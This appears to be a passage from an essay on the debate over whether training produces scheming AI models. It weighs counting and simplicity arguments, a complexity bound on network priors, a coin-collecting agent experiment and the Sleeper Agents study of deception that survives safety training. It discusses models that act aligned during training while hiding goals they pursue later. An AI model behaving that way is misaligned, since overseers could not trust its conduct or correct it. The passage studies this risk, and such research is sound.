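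Hubinger replied that this was the kind of counting argument he liked, but that it is hard to reason from such low-level properties to a high-level one like deception. He used Kolmogorov complexity because it is easy to reason about, and thought it captures some important facts about how networks generalize but is "clearly egregiously wrong" about others. He valued formal models for checking an argument's logic, not for proving its assumptions, and admitted that he had not published a careful formal version of the argument for deception. Another commenter answered that symbols of this kind can make an informal argument harder to criticize and make it seem more credible than it is.

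Hubinger is right that one should not count functions. Random networks compute some functions vastly more often than others, so one can infer almost nothing about a class's probability from the number of functions in it. Belrose is also right that a prior over programs is not a prior over networks. The argument for schemers needs to infer that a function is likely in a network because it has a short program, and parity shows that a short program is not enough.

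The disagreement over uniform priors continued in 2026. That May, a critic described counting arguments as arguments from ignorance, but conceded that ignorance is a reason to be uncertain about the goals of future systems. This concession is close to Carlsmith's hazy argument, which supports only assigning substantial weight, not a calculated probability.

### Applying the bound to goals

None of the participants works out what the 2018 bound implies about goals. The following analysis is based on the definitions and results above, and no experiment has tested it.

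The simplicity argument for schemers requires showing that some behaviour is probable, but the bound, P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK̃(f)−b), can only show that a behaviour is improbable. A schemer with a very simple goal could have a high prior probability or, like parity, a tiny one, without violating the bound. Comparing the upper bounds for two classes of model therefore doesn't show which class is more likely.

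Hubinger's formula for complexity also gives a bound in the wrong direction. The sum of its three parts is the length of one particular description of a model, so it can only be an upper limit on K(f). The behaviour may have a shorter description that does not mention goals. Proving that a non-schemer has a lower ceiling on its probability than a schemer would require a lower limit on the non-schemer's complexity, which no general method can supply.

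The bound also describes a network's behaviour rather than its goals. In the parameter-function map, the output is everything the network does on every input, so a goal inside the network affects this output only through behaviour. Hubinger assumes that a schemer and a non-schemer behave identically throughout training. On the training inputs, they then produce the same string of answers, with the same complexity and the same probability under random weights, so the bound cannot distinguish them on those inputs.

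A schemer and a non-schemer produce different outputs only on inputs where the schemer would act on its own goal, so the comparison depends on the complexity of their complete functions, including on those inputs. The relevant difference is K(schemer's function) − K(non-schemer's function), which includes more than the lengths of the two goals. The schemer's function must also specify how to recognize an opportunity and what to do afterwards, although much of this may follow from its world model.

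One could try to get around this by defining a map from weight settings to two labels, "schemer" and "not". Both labels have almost no complexity, so the bound on each would be close to 1 and would rule out nothing. Dingle and colleagues require a map to have many outputs for this reason. There is also no agreed rule for assigning the labels.

If we ignore all this and treat the bound as an estimate of probability, a saving of k bits changes the estimate by a factor of 2^(ak). For Carlsmith's 50-bit pointer, that factor is about 10^15 if a = 1, but only about 65,000 if a = 0.32, the slope that Dingle and colleagues used for RNA. Nobody has measured a slope for networks that pursue goals, so the same saving could have an overwhelming effect or a modest one.

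The number of functions in each class then matters as much as the saving. In Carlsmith's list of concepts, the trainers' goal takes 14 bits, and 100 possible schemer goals take 7 bits each. With a = 1, each schemer goal is 2^7 = 128 times as probable as the trainers' goal, and all 100 together are 12,800 times as probable. If scheming also requires 20 more bits for the reasoning involved, the ratio drops by a factor of about a million, and the non-schemer becomes about 80 times as probable as the schemers. The outcome therefore depends on a difference of about 20 bits, which is less than three characters of text and smaller than anyone can estimate.

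The class of non-schemers also contains many functions. There may be only one goal like God's in Hubinger's analogy, but a helpful assistant could phrase its answers in an enormous number of acceptable ways, and each way is a different function. With 50 extra bits of complexity, there can be 2^50 times as many functions, enough to cancel the whole factor of 10^15. The number of complex functions offset their lower probability in this way in the networks that Mingard and colleagues tested. Finding out whether the factor does cancel here would require counting the schemer and non-schemer functions at each level of complexity.

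Differences of this size also depend on the choice of programming language, because a translator between two languages is usually far longer than 50 bits. The trainers' goal may therefore take fewer bits to describe than the schemer's in one language and more in another. Carlsmith wondered when constants such as the translator's length matter, and they can determine which of two goals is simpler when the goals differ by a few dozen bits.

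Finally, the experiments on P(f) concern random weights. The systems in this debate usually learn to predict text first and are then trained further to follow instructions or complete tasks. Hubinger considers deceptive alignment unlikely in models that have only learned to predict text, and worries mainly about the later training. That training starts from a network that already has an elaborate model of the world, so the probability of ending at a given function differs from its probability under random weights. The conditional bound for mutations is closer to this situation, but Dingle and colleagues did not test it on the training of networks, and it is also only an upper bound.

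### Experiments close to the question

The experiments that support the bound did not measure goals, and the debate's evidence about goals came from studies that did not measure a prior.

A commenter on the essay cited a 2023 paper by Langosco and colleagues, who trained an agent to collect a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to go right instead of looking for the coin. Placing the coin at random in a couple of per cent of the training episodes was enough to correct this. The commenter saw this as evidence against the claim that trainers rarely get what they train for, because the agent learned the intended rule even though countless strange rules would also have fitted the new episodes.

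The video game experiment is a fair test of which rule an agent generalizes to, but not of scheming. Another commenter pointed out that every goal becomes compatible with training once a model can scheme, and that the agent in the game was far too limited to do so. The few extra episodes also worked only because the two rules led to different actions in them. Hubinger's argument concerns the case where the rules lead to the same actions in every training episode.

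Hubinger put more weight on experiments than on theory. He cited his own project *Sleeper Agents*, which trained models to behave deceptively and then tested whether safety training removed the deception. It did in small models but not in large ones, whose written reasoning remained deceptive. He regarded this as the best available evidence that training does not by itself remove deceptive reasoning. A critic replied that the researchers had trained the behaviour in directly, so the result is weak evidence about deception that arises as a means to some other goal.

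The experiment shows whether a deceptive function persists once SGD has reached it, whereas the counting and simplicity arguments concern how often SGD reaches one. Under the volume hypothesis, answering that question requires comparing the total volume of weight settings that score well and scheme with the total volume of those that score well and don't scheme. An estimate of the local volume around a single schemer would not give the total for all schemers. Calculating that total would also require a test that recognizes a schemer from its weights or from its behaviour outside training, because schemers are assumed to behave like non-schemers during training.
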